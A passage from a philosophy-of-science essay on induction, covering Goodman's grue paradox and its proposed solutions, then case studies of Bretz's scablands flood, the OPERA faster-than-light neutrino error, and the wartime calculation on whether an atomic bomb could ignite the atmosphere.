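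$$\text{Grue}(x)\iff\big(E(x)\text{ and }G(x)\big)\text{ or }\big(\text{not }E(x)\text{ and }B(x)\big).$$

People sometimes take this to mean that grue emeralds change colour in 2050. They don't. A green emerald that someone examines today is grue and stays green for ever. A blue one that stays buried until 2051 is grue as well, and it was always blue. (Jewellers use the word "emerald" only for green stones, so a blue one would have another name, but philosophers ignore this for the sake of the example.)

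Suppose someone takes the uniformity of nature to mean that *every* observed uniformity continues. He then holds that if all the emeralds examined so far share a property, all emeralds have it. This is unrestricted uniformity, because he places no limit on which properties count.

1. All the emeralds that people have examined so far are green.
2. People examined all of them before 2050, so they are all grue too.
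3. By the principle applied to "green", all emeralds are green.
4. By the principle applied to "grue", all emeralds are grue.
5. Take an emerald that someone first examines in 2051. By step 3 it is green. By step 4 it is grue, and since nobody examined it before 2050, it must be blue.
6. Nothing is both green and blue all over, so the principle has led to a contradiction.

The argument assumes that at least one emerald remains to be observed. If miners had already examined every emerald that will ever exist, the principle would be true of emeralds but useless. If anything remains to be observed, unrestricted uniformity is strictly self-contradictory.

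We can derive a contradiction even without an invented word. Every emerald examined so far was examined before 2050. By the principle, every emerald is examined before 2050, including one that nobody sees until 2051. Goodman's word goes further by giving us a rival prediction about something we care about, the colour of the stone.

Saying only that observed uniformities *probably* continue doesn't help. If all of the million emeralds examined so far were green, the rule of succession gives a chance of 1,000,001 in 1,000,002 that the next one is green. If the next one is the emerald from 2051, the same rule applied to "grue" gives the same chance that it is blue. The two chances add up to almost 2, but the probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes can't add up to more than 1. Mathematicians have to decide which properties to count before they use the rule.

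Perfect uniformity remains consistent despite the argument. In a world where all emeralds are green, they follow an exact law, and in a world where all emeralds are grue, they follow a different one. Both worlds are possible and perfectly uniform. The contradiction arises only if someone requires both laws to hold, as he does when he treats every regularity in his experience as a complete law. Making that mistake about one regularity is merely self-undermining, but making it about all of them at once is contradictory.

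### Entrenchment

Any repair has to limit the principle to some properties and give a reason for choosing them. One obvious reason to exclude "grue" is that it is artificial, because its definition mentions a date. Goodman answers that whether the definition mentions a date depends on the language we start from. An object is *bleen* if it is blue and someone examines it before 2050, or if it is green and nobody does. People who grew up with the words "grue" and "bleen" would need a date to define our word "green", which would apply to grue things examined before 2050 and bleen things not examined before then.

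The words still differ in how we apply them. We can see that a stone is green without knowing the date, but to tell whether a newly dug stone is grue, we must also know the date. This is a good reason to think that our senses respond to green and not to grue. But people learned this fact about light and eyes from experience, so it does not give us a rule of logic that would exclude "grue" before we learned anything.

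Goodman's own solution relies on the history of language. People have used "green", and other words for the same things, in many predictions, while hardly anyone has made one with "grue", so he calls "green" better *entrenched*. When two hypotheses fit all the evidence and conflict about new cases, Goodman says we should reject the one whose words are less entrenched. Scientists can still introduce new terms, since he allows a term to inherit some entrenchment from related older ones.

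Goodman's rule describes fairly well what people do, but it does not show that they are right. If our ancestors had made their predictions with "grue", we ought to expect blue emeralds in 2051 under his rule, even though the emeralds would be the same colour whatever our ancestors had said.

The prince's case shows that Goodman's rule can lead to a wrong prediction. Water can be said to have a certain property if it is liquid above the freezing point or solid below it. This property is defined like "grue", with a temperature in place of a date. All the water the prince has seen has this property and is also liquid. People in his country have often made predictions about liquids but never about this odd combination, so by Goodman's rule he should expect water to stay liquid in Muscovy. But water freezes there in winter, so the odd property is the one that continues to hold.

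### Natural properties

Other philosophers have tried to base the distinction on the world instead of language. W. V. Quine argued in 1969 that induction works for natural kinds, groups of things that really resemble each other. David Lewis held in 1983 that some properties are more *natural* than others, and that things that share them are alike in a way that grue things are not. Green emeralds look alike, while a collection of grue things would contain both green and blue stones. On this view, we should expect only natural properties to continue. Since "grue" and "green" are not equally natural, we can no longer derive the contradiction.

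It is hard to know which properties are natural. Quine thought that we are born with a rough sense of similarity, which natural selection favoured because creatures that sorted things badly tended to die before they could reproduce. But natural selection has acted only in the past, and a creature that expected grue things to stay grue would have survived just as well as one that expected green things to stay green, because both would have made the same predictions about events before 2050. Scientists can correct our inborn sense of similarity, as they did when they classed whales with mammals, but they do this by more induction.

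Even someone who knows which properties are natural has to decide how much to favour them. David Builes, in *The Ineffability of Induction*, imagines that God gives us two books, each a complete description of a possible world, and tells us one describes ours. The books agree about everything up to the present, but in one nature stays regular, and in the other it goes "haywire" at some point in the future. Both fit our evidence perfectly, so if we think the regular book is more likely, we must have a reason other than evidence. Builes asks whether we should favour it by 60 to 40 or by 90 to 10, and finds any such choice arbitrary.

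Builes then argues that no finite preference is enough. An apple dropped tomorrow might accelerate at the usual 9.8 metres per second squared, or at any other value between 0 and 10. There is a possible world for each value, and there are too many to list, even in an infinite sequence. He proves that if each irregular world has some fraction of the regular world's probability, however small, then infinitely many of them have at least some fixed fraction of it, such as a thousandth. A thousand such worlds would together be at least as probable as the regular one, and a million would be at least a thousand times as probable. Since there are infinitely many, the regular world must have probability zero.

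To avoid this, we have to think the regular world infinitely more probable than almost any single rival. Builes considers this too dogmatic, since we would be doing it without any evidence, but it is less dogmatic than it sounds. If someone gives an exact law a prior probability of one per cent and spreads the rest evenly over the other possible chances, he treats the law as infinitely more probable than any one of those chances. He still gives them 99 per cent between them, and he will abandon the law at the first exception. Builes is right that this starting point does not come from evidence. A believer in natural properties has to accept some preference of this kind, and experience can't determine how strong it should be.

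### Salmon and Sober on the missing assumption

Wesley Salmon, an American philosopher of science, argued in 1953 that we should stop looking for a principle of uniformity to support all of induction. The principle that nature is uniform in every respect is false, because the seasons change, people grow old, and a man who has woken up every morning of his life will one day not wake up. The weaker principle that nature is uniform in some respects is very probably true, but nobody can use it to predict the colour of the next emerald, because colour may not be one of those respects. We could make the principle useful by listing the respects in which nature is uniform, but we would have to compile the list by induction, so the principle could not justify induction.

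Every induction needs some assumption about the unobserved, but as Elliott Sober pointed out in 1988, it doesn't follow that they all need the same one. That would be like concluding that everyone has the same birthday because everyone has a birthday. So the need for assumptions doesn't show that we must be relying on a general principle of uniformity.

Sober applied this to emeralds in *No Model, No Inference* (1994). If all emeralds are green, the emeralds that people examine before 2050 are certain to be green. If all emeralds are grue, they are certain to be green as well. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and

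$$\frac{\Pr(\text{all green}\mid\text{record})}{\Pr(\text{all grue}\mid\text{record})}=\frac{\Pr(\text{all green})}{\Pr(\text{all grue})}.$$

Finding more green emeralds does not change the odds between the two hypotheses. Sober thinks we cannot determine what those odds should be by logic alone. They depend on a *model*, which is a set of assumptions about the process that produced the observations and how that process connects them to the cases we want to predict.

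We should expect the grue-like pattern when a suitable model predicts it. For example, an inspector might examine every sweet on the day a factory makes it. All have been green so far, but he has seen a signed order for the factory to switch to blue dye at the start of 2050. He should expect blue sweets from then on, although he has never seen one. A second inspector with the same record, who has not seen the order, should expect green ones. Neither is reasoning badly; they disagree because they know different things about the factory.

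This explains why people find "grue" absurd for emeralds but would accept something like it for sweets. But Sober's answer does not help someone who has no model. The inspector trusts the order because factories have usually carried out their orders, so his model rests on earlier inductions. Those inductions needed models too, so a sceptic like Hume could ask where the first model came from.

### Norton's local facts

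John Norton, a philosopher of physics, reached a similar view in *A Material Theory of Induction* (2003). He holds that no general form makes an induction good. He compares two inferences with the same form: some samples of bismuth melt at 271 °C, so all samples do; and some samples of wax melt at a certain temperature, so all samples do. The bismuth inference is strong even from a few samples, because bismuth is an element and samples of an element generally have the same physical properties. The wax inference is weak even from many samples, because "wax" names many different mixtures, which melt at different temperatures. We judge each inference by a fact about the material, and Norton concludes that all induction is local in this way.

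His theory applies easily to emeralds. An emerald is green because small amounts of chromium or vanadium in the crystal absorb some colours of light and let others through. This process doesn't depend on when anyone first looks at the stone. If a chemist finds the same metals in the same kind of crystal in 2051, he has good reason to expect it to be green.

The facts that support these inferences can also have exceptions. White phosphorus melts at 44 °C and red phosphorus does not, although both are forms of one element. Someone who relied on the rule about elements after melting only white phosphorus would be wrong about red phosphorus. He could discover the mistake by studying how the atoms are arranged in each form, but not by melting more white phosphorus.

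Critics object that Norton only moves the problem. Chemists learned by induction that samples of an element are generally alike, so they must have relied on another local fact, and on another to learn that one. This series either never ends or returns to where it started. Norton replies in later work that the facts support each other like the stones of an arch, where no single stone holds up all the rest. For example, chemists use facts about light to identify elements, and physicists use known elements to study light.

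The comparison to an arch describes well how scientists work, and it explains how they can find and replace a faulty claim. It doesn't answer Hume, because every claim in the arch rests on past evidence. Norton's theory also offers little help in a field that nobody has studied, because people know few facts about the subject and so have little to support any prediction, however long the record.

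A suitably restricted assumption of uniformity avoids Goodman's contradiction. A chemist who expects emeralds with the same composition to keep the same colour need not also expect them to stay grue, so he will never have to say that one stone is both green and blue. He may still be wrong, since a regularity can fail even when it is consistent to assume it. He expects this one to continue because of what he knows about crystals and light.

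Jevons gives Bode's law, a numerical pattern in the planets' distances from the Sun, as an example of a regularity that people relied on without such knowledge. He counted nine places in the planetary system that fitted it more or less exactly, and by the rule of succession he put the chance that the next planet beyond Neptune would fit at 10 in 11. But he noted that "no reason is known for the coincidence", and that Neptune itself could barely count as fitting, which greatly weakened the result. Newton's law also had a long record, but astronomers could connect it with falling bodies, tides and comets. They therefore had much better grounds for using it to predict where a new planet would move than for using Bode's law to predict where one would be.

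Someone who knows how a process works cannot always predict when a regularity will end. Babbage, who knew his engine better than anyone, was certain that each new pattern followed necessarily from the mechanism, but he admitted that mathematicians could not calculate when the more distant patterns would begin.

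## A flood geologists ruled out and neutrinos that seemed faster than light

Experts who know how a process works can still misjudge a report that conflicts with all their experience. In 1923 the geologist J Harlen Bretz claimed that an enormous flood had carved canyons across eastern Washington State in a very short time, and most geologists resisted the idea for decades. In 2011 a team of physicists reported that neutrinos, particles that pass through rock almost unhindered, had travelled faster than light, and most physicists did not believe it. Bretz turned out to be right, but the neutrino result was an error caused by a badly connected cable.

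### A waterfall without a river

The Columbia Plateau in eastern Washington consists of thick layers of basalt, a dark volcanic rock, under rolling hills of loess, a fine wind-blown soil. But long strips of the plateau, which local people call scablands, have no loess. Their bare rock forms a maze of canyons, basins and dry waterfalls. Before Bretz, most geologists accepted a government surveyor's 1882 explanation for the Grand Coulee, one of the great canyons. He thought a glacier had blocked the Columbia River and forced it across the plateau.

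Baker (2008) recounts in *The Spokane Flood debates* that Bretz first wondered about the region in about 1909, when he was a schoolteacher in Seattle. A new map showed a huge dry cataract with no river leading to it, and the geologists he asked could not explain it. In 1922, by then a geologist at the University of Chicago, he began to explore the plateau with his students.

He found that water had crossed the ridges between valleys in many places and at several levels, which GSA Today (2022) gives as his main reason for proposing a flood. An ordinary river stays in its valley, so the water must have filled whole valleys and spilled over their sides. Mounds of gravel high above the valley floors were shaped like the bars that form on a river bed. The water had also swept away more than 400 square miles of loess hills averaging 200 feet high, and in places had cut 100 to 200 feet into the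 basalt.

Bretz deliberately avoided mentioning a catastrophe in his first paper on the scablands. In his second, also from 1923, he called the event "a debacle which swept the Columbia Plateau". National Geographic (2017) quotes him as saying that all other hypotheses "meet fatal objections".

He then looked for evidence that could refute him. All the water from the scablands must have drained into the valleys of the Snake and Columbia rivers. If those valleys showed no sign of a great flood, he wrote, "the hypothesis is wrong". He traced the flood down both valleys. Where all the channels converge, the water had stood more than 200 metres above the modern river, and near Portland it had left a delta of 500 square kilometres. A colleague calculated that nearly two million cubic metres of water had passed every second, roughly ten times the average flow of the Amazon.

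### The meeting of January 1927

The Geological Society of Washington devoted its whole meeting of 12 January 1927 to the flood. University of Chicago Magazine's *Legacy* reports that some geologists of the time called the meeting "a lynching". The society's page *Meeting 423* lists 37 people present and no minutes. According to Baker, several audience members read prepared criticisms, which Bretz answered at the meeting and in later papers.

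W. C. Alden of the US Geological Survey, who had never visited the scablands, objected that an ice sheet could not melt fast enough to supply so much water, and he did not believe all the channels had formed at once. G. R. Mansfield doubted that any flood could erode basalt so quickly. Oscar Meinzer, who had studied the region, thought the Columbia River, swollen by meltwater, could have cut the channels one after another as it sank to lower levels.

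The Quincy Basin was a problem for Meinzer's explanation because its four great outlets have floors at about the same height. Bretz took this to mean that water had poured through all four at once. Meinzer suggested instead that the river had cut them one at a time and that later ground movement had brought them level. This was possible, but only if the ground had moved by just the right amount at each outlet.

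The critics' best objection was that Bretz could not say where the water had come from. He had considered a sudden warming of the climate and an eruption under the ice, of the kind that causes floods in Iceland. James Gilluly calculated that neither could have produced the flow. A cubic kilometre of cooling basalt lava gives off enough heat to melt around fifteen cubic kilometres of ice. By a rough estimate, a volcano would have had to pour out about ten cubic kilometres of lava every day to keep up Bretz's flow. The Icelandic eruption of 1783, one of the largest in recorded history, produced about fifteen cubic kilometres in eight months. The flood was possible only if the water had collected somewhere beforehand.

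### Constant laws and constant rates

Geologists had a further reason to dislike the idea. In *Principles of Geology* (1830–33), Charles Lyell tried to explain the earth's past by "causes now in operation", such as rivers, rain and volcanoes working slowly over immense periods. The philosopher William Whewell named this approach *uniformitarianism*. Lyell's opponents explained the same rocks by great catastrophes, and some had identified the latest one with Noah's flood. By the 1920s, many geologists regarded a giant flood as the kind of explanation their field had moved beyond.

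The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould argued in *Is Uniformitarianism Necessary?* (1965) that "uniformitarianism" covered two different assumptions. *Methodological* uniformitarianism is the assumption that the laws of nature are the same at all times and places. Gould thought every science needs this assumption to reason from the observed to the unobserved, so geologists did not need a special name for it. *Substantive* uniformitarianism is the claim that geological change has always gone on at about the same rate or under the same conditions. Evidence can refute this claim, and Gould rejected it as an unjustified limit on the hypotheses geologists may consider.

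Rates can change while the laws of nature stay constant. Ice is about nine-tenths as dense as water, so a lake behind a glacier can begin to lift its dam once the water reaches about nine-tenths of the height of the ice. The lake rises for decades, losing little water, and then may empty within days. The same laws hold throughout, just as Babbage's engine followed the same rule throughout. People who watch rivers for two centuries will probably not see an event that happens once in ten thousand years, so they can learn little from their record about whether such events occur.

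In 1938, after four summers in the field, Richard Foster Flint of Yale, who became Bretz's most serious critic, attributed one of the main scabland tracts to "leisurely streams with normal discharge". Flint thought the streams had first filled the valleys with gravel and then cut down through it, and that the supposed bars were the gravel that remained. To show that an ordinary river could carve basalt in this way, he pointed to similar landforms along the Snake River in Idaho, where he knew of no claims of unusual floods. In 1968 the geologist H. E. Malde showed that a catastrophic flood from the ancient Lake Bonneville had scoured that part of the valley too. Flint had relied on constant rates, taking the river's present flow as a guide to its flow throughout the past.

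Baker, who knew and admired Bretz, blames the long resistance to Bretz on Lyell's version of uniformitarianism. This explanation fits Flint better than it fits Gilluly, whose calculation rested on the heat needed to melt ice, a matter of physical law. But the calculation counted only against the two sources of water Bretz had suggested, and a flood from another source would not have violated any physical law.

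The critics had also recently seen a flood hypothesis refuted. In 1882 the Yale geologist James Dana had argued that an immense flood from melting ice shaped the landforms of the Connecticut valley, and Flint made part of his early reputation by showing that Dana was wrong. Someone who had just refuted one great glacial flood could reasonably ask for strong evidence of another, as Huxley's canon requires, but was less justified in assuming that normal streams must be a sufficient explanation.

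### The lake in Montana

In 1910 J. T. Pardee of the US Geological Survey had described the traces of a huge glacial lake in western Montana. A lobe of the ice sheet had blocked a river valley, and the water behind it had formed Lake Missoula, which held as much as 2,000 cubic kilometres. Pardee suggested this lake to Bretz as a source in 1925. Bretz resisted at first because he thought that the flood was older than the lake, that the lake held too little water, and that ice had covered the 100 kilometres between the dam and the scablands. By 1928 he had changed his mind. At the flow his colleague had estimated, the lake would have emptied in about twelve days.

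Many geologists still looked for other explanations. Ira Allison accepted that deep water had covered the region, but proposed that floating ice had jammed in the Columbia gorge and made the river back up. He hoped this revision would make the flood "more generally acceptable". Others thought glaciers had carved the rock.

In June 1940 Pardee spoke at a scientific meeting in Seattle, which Bretz did not attend. He described ripple marks on the floor of the old lake. They resembled those that a current leaves in sand, but they were made of coarse gravel, stood up to 15 metres high and lay up to 150 metres apart. A lake that drained slowly could not have produced them, so Pardee concluded that the ice dam had failed suddenly. He did not say where the water had gone, but members of the audience did. Flint, who missed the talk, then led a field trip to the scablands. At each stop he had chosen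 to illustrate his own hypothesis, some of his companions attributed what they saw to a flood from Lake Missoula.

Pardee may have suspected this much earlier. In a 1922 memorandum, his superior, Alden, wrote that Pardee's findings in the scablands called for caution and warned against "premature publication". Pardee submitted his full paper on the lake in 1941, a few months after he retired, when Alden no longer had to review it.

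Bretz returned in 1952, aged about 70, with two colleagues, one of whose jobs was to doubt every interpretation. New survey maps showed giant ripples on many of the gravel bars, including one whose surface Flint had described as a river terrace. The results, published in 1956, convinced most geologists, though Flint's 1971 textbook still gave the scablands only one sentence. Bretz had once argued for a single flood, but *The Lake Missoula Floods and the Channeled Scabland* (Bretz, 1969) describes repeated outbursts of the lake. In 1979 the Geological Society of America awarded him its highest honour.

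Geologists have since become more willing to accept rare, violent events. Harris (2022) notes in *Miracles and the Uniformity of Nature* that most geologists now regard much of the earth's history as episodic, not smooth as Lyell supposed.

### Sixty nanoseconds early

OPERA was a detector in the Gran Sasso laboratory, under a mountain in central Italy. CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, sent it a beam of neutrinos through 730 kilometres of rock. Light would cover that distance in a vacuum in about 2.4 milliseconds. In September 2011, Adam, Agafonova and colleagues reported in *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector* that the neutrinos arrived 60.7 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) sooner than light would have. That would put them about 18 metres ahead of the light, at a speed 2.48 parts in 100,000 above the speed of light.

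CERN produced the neutrinos by firing protons at a graphite target in pulses of 10,500 nanoseconds. The team could not time each neutrino separately because they could not tell which moment of the pulse it came from. Instead, they recorded the shape of each pulse, added the pulses together, and looked for the time shift that best matched them to the arrivals of about 16,000 neutrinos. They knew the distance to within 20 centimetres. They synchronised the two sites with satellite receivers and atomic clocks, and the German national institute of measurement checked the link.

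They gave a statistical uncertainty of 6.9 nanoseconds and a systematic one, from possible errors in the equipment, of 7.4. Combining the two gives

$$\frac{60.7}{\sqrt{6.9^2+7.4^2}}\approx\frac{60.7}{10.1}\approx6.0.$$

The neutrinos were therefore early by six times the total uncertainty, which physicists call a significance of six sigma. If the errors follow the usual bell-shaped curve, chance would produce a deviation that large about twice in a billion experiments. But this figure accounts only for the errors the team had thought of and estimated. It does not include the probability that they had missed one.

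The team understood this and wrote that it would keep searching for unknown errors and would "deliberately" attempt no theoretical interpretation. CERN said in *OPERA experiment reports anomaly in flight time of neutrinos* (2011) that the result conflicted with well-established laws of nature, and it asked for independent measurements. Other physicists were less restrained, and *The Phantom of the OPERA* (2011) counted more than a hundred papers about the anomaly within about two months.

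### The supernova of 1987

The law in question was Einstein's theory of relativity. Giudice, Sibiryakov and Strumia (2011) point out in *Interpreting OPERA results on superluminal neutrino* that if relativity is right and neutrinos travel faster than light, some observers would see the neutrinos arrive in Italy before they left CERN. To avoid this, physicists would have to give up the principle that the laws of nature are the same for all observers moving at constant velocity.

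Physicists also had a much longer race between neutrinos and light. In 1987 they saw a star explode about 160,000 light years away. If its neutrinos had exceeded the speed of light by as much as OPERA's, they would have arrived earlier than the light by

$$160{,}000\ \text{years}\times2.48\times10^{-5}\approx4\ \text{years}.$$

Three detectors recorded neutrinos from the explosion about three hours before the first photograph of its light, according to *Challenges Confronting Superluminal Neutrino Models* (Evslin, 2011). Astronomers expect neutrinos to arrive some hours before the light, because they escape from a collapsing star before the explosion reaches its surface. For these neutrinos to have travelled at OPERA's speed, the star would have had to emit them four years after its light. *Superluminal Neutrinos without Revolution* (2011) calls such a delay "puzzling, and perhaps even implausible",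 but adds that nobody had established in detail how such stars explode.

A better explanation was that perhaps only high-energy neutrinos outran light, since the supernova's neutrinos had roughly a thousandth of the energy of OPERA's. Earlier experiments at high energies had ruled out only deviations larger than about 4 parts in 100,000, and OPERA's was smaller than that. Clifford's warning about his triangle applied here too, because relativity had passed many exact tests, but no direct test of high-energy neutrinos had been exact enough to exclude OPERA's result.

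Giudice and colleagues therefore asked whether the excess speed could grow with energy fast enough to satisfy both observations. OPERA's data showed no sign of such growth. The team had split some of its neutrinos into two groups, with average energies of 13.9 and 42.9 billion electronvolts. If the excess grew with the square of the energy, the second group should have arrived early by roughly nine times as much as the first. They arrived 53 and 67 nanoseconds early, with an uncertainty of about 18 nanoseconds on each.

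Measurements of electrons were further evidence against the claim. Neutrinos and electrons affect each other through the weak nuclear force, so if neutrinos travel faster than light, electrons should too, though by less. Giudice and colleagues estimated that electrons would exceed the speed of light by at least about one part in a billion. Experiments had already ruled out an excess more than a hundred thousand times smaller. Giudice and colleagues could construct models that met the conditions on neutrinos, but they called the limits on electrons "a formidable obstacle".

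### A connector and a clock

From 22 October to 6 November 2011 CERN repeated the experiment with pulses three nanoseconds long, so that the team could match each neutrino to its pulse. The 20 neutrinos they recorded also arrived early. This ruled out a mistake in fitting the earlier, long pulses to the arrivals, but the team had used the same clock at Gran Sasso both times.

That clock received its time signal from the surface through an optical fibre 8.3 kilometres long. The team measured the delay in the fibre in 2006 and 2007 and got the same value both times. In December 2011 they measured it again and found that it had grown by about 73 nanoseconds. By mid-February they had traced the difference to a fibre connector that someone had not screwed in properly. The loose connector let less light reach the receiver, so its electronics took longer to register each signal. The clock therefore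 ran behind, and every neutrino seemed to arrive early.

The team had wrongly assumed that a delay they had measured twice would stay the same. This was an ordinary assumption of moderate uniformity, much weaker than anything in relativity.

They also found that the detector's own oscillator ran slightly fast. Its error built up over each 0.6-second cycle, to at most 74 nanoseconds, and made the neutrinos seem to arrive later than they did. Correcting for the cable alone would have changed the result from 61 nanoseconds early to about 12 nanoseconds late. With both corrections and some other changes to the analysis, the team's final figure was 6.5 nanoseconds early, with a statistical uncertainty of 7.4 and a systematic one of about 8, which is consistent with the speed of light.

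The team at ICARUS, another Gran Sasso detector with its own timing system, had meanwhile reached the same conclusion independently. In March 2012 it reported that none of the seven neutrinos it had detected from the short pulses had travelled faster than light. In June, four experiments at Gran Sasso, including OPERA, gave the same result. CERN's research director said that this was "what we all expected deep down".

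### What people could have known in advance

Most geologists disbelieved Bretz and were wrong, whereas most physicists were right to disbelieve OPERA before anyone knew about the connector. We can say the physicists judged better only if the two cases differed in a way that people could have seen at the time.

Bretz's flood conflicted only with the rates geologists were used to, while OPERA's neutrinos conflicted with a law physicists had tested in many ways. This difference was a good reason to think the flood more likely at the outset, but it cannot settle such cases alone. Mercury's orbit conflicted with Newton's law of gravitation, the best-tested law of its day, and the law was inexact.

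Independent evidence would have given the right answer about Mercury, Bretz and OPERA. Different astronomers had measured Mercury's motion and found the same discrepancy. Bretz's evidence came from several kinds of landform across 500 kilometres, and a mistake about a gravel bar near Spokane could not have produced a delta at Portland. All of it depended on his interpretation, but other people could go and look. In the 1930s he answered a critic by taking a party to the scablands and sifting the soil with a kitchen colander. Above a certain height he found only silt, and below it he found pebbles that the water had left. OPERA's 16,000 neutrinos were not independent evidence, because the same timing error affected them all. MINOS, an experiment in the United States, had earlier found a similar excess, but its uncertainty was so large that the result was also compatible with no excess. The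 evidence from the supernova and from electrons was against OPERA's result.

Varying the distance would have been a better test. Giudice and colleagues suggested a Japanese experiment, T2K, whose neutrinos travel only 295 kilometres. If neutrinos flew faster than light by OPERA's margin, they would arrive there about 25 nanoseconds early instead of OPERA's 61, whereas many timing errors would not shrink with the distance. According to CERN Courier's *OPERA reports time-of-flight anomaly* (2011), the MINOS team also planned to improve its measurement. Bretz's test of the lower valleys was similar, since he too predicted what people would find in a place they had not yet examined.

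Neither report had a satisfactory mechanism. In early 1927 Bretz had no adequate source of water, and in 2011 theorists had no model that fitted the limits on electrons. Someone who accepted only reports with a known mechanism would have rejected both. But Bretz needed only a large store of water near the ice, and Pardee had described one in print seventeen years before the meeting. The theorists trying to explain OPERA's result had considered known and hypothetical processes, and these kept conflicting with other measurements. A missing mechanism is weaker evidence against a report when nobody has yet looked hard for one.

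A careful geologist in 1927 could therefore have suspended judgement and visited the scablands. When OPERA reported its result in 2011, a careful physicist could have been confident that it was wrong even if he couldn't identify the mistake, as long as he still wanted other experiments to check it.

### The outsiders nobody remembers

Defending an unpopular idea by pointing out that experts rejected Bretz too is misleading, because people retell the stories of outsiders who turned out to be right and forget most of the others. Suppose geologists reject a thousand startling hypotheses, ten of which are true. If writers retell the stories of eight true ones and two false ones, a reader who knows only those stories will think that rejected ideas are right four times out of five, when the real figure is one in a hundred.

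Bretz did not take opposition as evidence that he was right. He wrote in 1928 that geology "is plagued with extravagant ideas" that come from faulty observation, and that his own idea might be one of them. He asked his critics to show him the errors.

William Hobbs, an eminent expert on glaciers, was a now-forgotten outsider in the dispute over the scablands. He believed that a lobe of the ice sheet had carved them and that winds blowing off it had laid down the loess. He spent two seasons in the field with grants from two learned societies, but their reviewers rejected his manuscript, and he had it printed privately in 1947. Although the glacier he proposed had never existed, Hobbs had much the same reasons as Bretz to feel that his colleagues would not listen.

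The refuted claims that people remember are also a selected sample. OPERA's team published its methods in detail, invited criticism from the whole field, and within five months announced the faults that explained its result. Few startling measurements are examined by so many experts or can be checked with a second detector in the same laboratory.

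## The first nuclear tests and the particle colliders

Geologists could visit Bretz's scablands, and physicists could repeat OPERA's measurement. Nobody can check a claim this way when the event is in the future and might leave no one alive to learn from it. In 1942 a group of American physicists asked whether an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere, and half a century later others asked whether a particle collider might destroy the earth. Both groups had to answer by calculation before anyone ran the experiment.

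### Whether a bomb could ignite the air

Air is mostly nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei that collide hard enough can fuse and release energy. At a meeting in Berkeley in the summer of 1942, Edward Teller suggested that an atomic bomb might heat the air enough to start this reaction, which would heat more air and spread around the world. Wiescher and Langanke (2024) recount in *Manhattan Project astrophysics* that J. Robert Oppenheimer travelled by train to discuss the danger with Arthur Compton, a senior physicist on the project. Compton later said it would have been "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind (quoted in Inside Science, *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*).

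Hans Bethe, who led the project's theorists, estimated that the danger was very small, though nobody had measured how often nitrogen nuclei fuse when they collide. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, by the philosopher Toby Ord (2022), reports that further calculations convinced even Teller, whose early assumptions had been extremely pessimistic. When the first bomb exploded in July 1945, James Conant, one of the project's leaders, saw the flash and thought for a moment that the atmosphere had caught fire.

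Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the argument in a classified report in 1946. Burning can spread only if each newly heated region gains energy faster than it loses it. The gain comes from fusion. The loss comes mainly from electrons, which take up energy from the hot nuclei and radiate it as X-rays. Air is transparent to these X-rays, so the energy escapes. The three physicists compared the two rates at each temperature:

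$$\text{safety factor}=\frac{\text{rate of energy loss}}{\text{rate of energy production}}.$$

The burning dies out as long as the ratio of energy loss to energy gain is above 1. "Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" used the more dangerous value wherever a quantity was uncertain. Even in a version of the calculation where nitrogen nuclei fuse practically every time they touch, the loss was greater than the gain at every temperature.

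The safety factor did fall as the temperature rose, which they called "disquieting". But only bombs far larger than any then planned could heat enough air to the temperatures that worried them. In a volume of air that large, light would also collide with the hot electrons and carry away still more energy.

"Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" concluded that it was "unreasonable to expect" a nuclear reaction to spread through the atmosphere. It left open a "distant possibility" that air could burn in some more complicated way, and warned that even a reaction that stopped within a few hundred metres might contaminate the whole world. Because the argument was complex and few measurements supported it, the paper called further work "highly desirable".

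Later evidence supported the 1946 report's conclusion that a nuclear bomb would not ignite the air. In the early 1950s physicists at Oak Ridge built an accelerator and found that nitrogen nuclei fuse less easily than the report had assumed. In 1961 the Soviet Union exploded a 50-megaton bomb, about 2,500 times as powerful as the first nuclear bomb, without doing so. But Wiescher and Langanke name one reaction that the report's three experts left out when they looked for dangerous reactions in air. Neutrons from a bomb turn some nitrogen into radioactive carbon. This started no fire, but by the 1960s the tests had doubled the proportion of this carbon in the atmosphere.

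Teller thought the first test had been the riskiest. He told Enrico Fermi in October 1945 that their conclusions about that test had depended on "longer extrapolations from known facts". Ord adds that the physicists assessed the risk in secret, without outside review, and had a strong motive to find that the bomb was safe to test. He suggests that a second team could have analysed the problem independently, while another looked for the best arguments against going ahead.

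### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a thermonuclear bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Its planners expected a yield of 6 megatons and got 15, according to the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014). Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* gives the prediction as 6 to 7 megatons. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) explains that the designers had wrongly treated one component as inert, though the National Security Archive says the exact reasons for the miscalculation remain classified.

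The fallout made many people in the Marshall Islands seriously ill, and the authorities evacuated 236 of them. It also contaminated the 23 crew members of a Japanese fishing boat that was 14 miles outside the area the US Navy had closed. One of the crew died that September.

Ord thinks Castle Bravo should make us less confident in the wartime calculation about the atmosphere. By 1954 the weapons physicists knew more about thermonuclear reactions and had worked on the problem for longer, but they still made a serious mistake.

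Castle Bravo's designers, however, wanted to predict the yield as closely as they could, so their estimate could be too high or too low. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller wanted an upper limit, so they deliberately exaggerated the dangers they considered. Exaggerating protects against a poor estimate of a known reaction, but not against leaving a reaction out, which was the mistake Castle Bravo's designers made. The test is famous because the prediction failed, so we can't infer from it how often such predictions fail. But it shows that experts can get a calculation wrong even when lives depend on it.

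### A billion experiments on the Sun

The official history of the Manhattan Project gave another reason to think that no bomb would destroy the earth, the "general stability of matter in the observable universe". Stars are extremely hot and last for billions of years. Physicists later relied on a more exact argument of this type when people began to worry about colliders, machines that smash together particles moving at nearly the speed of light. Critics of the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) in New York State and the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN feared three disasters:

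- *Vacuum decay.* Empty space might not be in its state of lowest energy. A collision could then start a change to a lower state, which would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything in its path.
- *Strange matter.* A collision might produce a clump of an unfamiliar kind of matter, called a strangelet, that converts ordinary matter into more of itself.
- *Black holes.* A collision might produce a tiny black hole that slowly consumes the earth.

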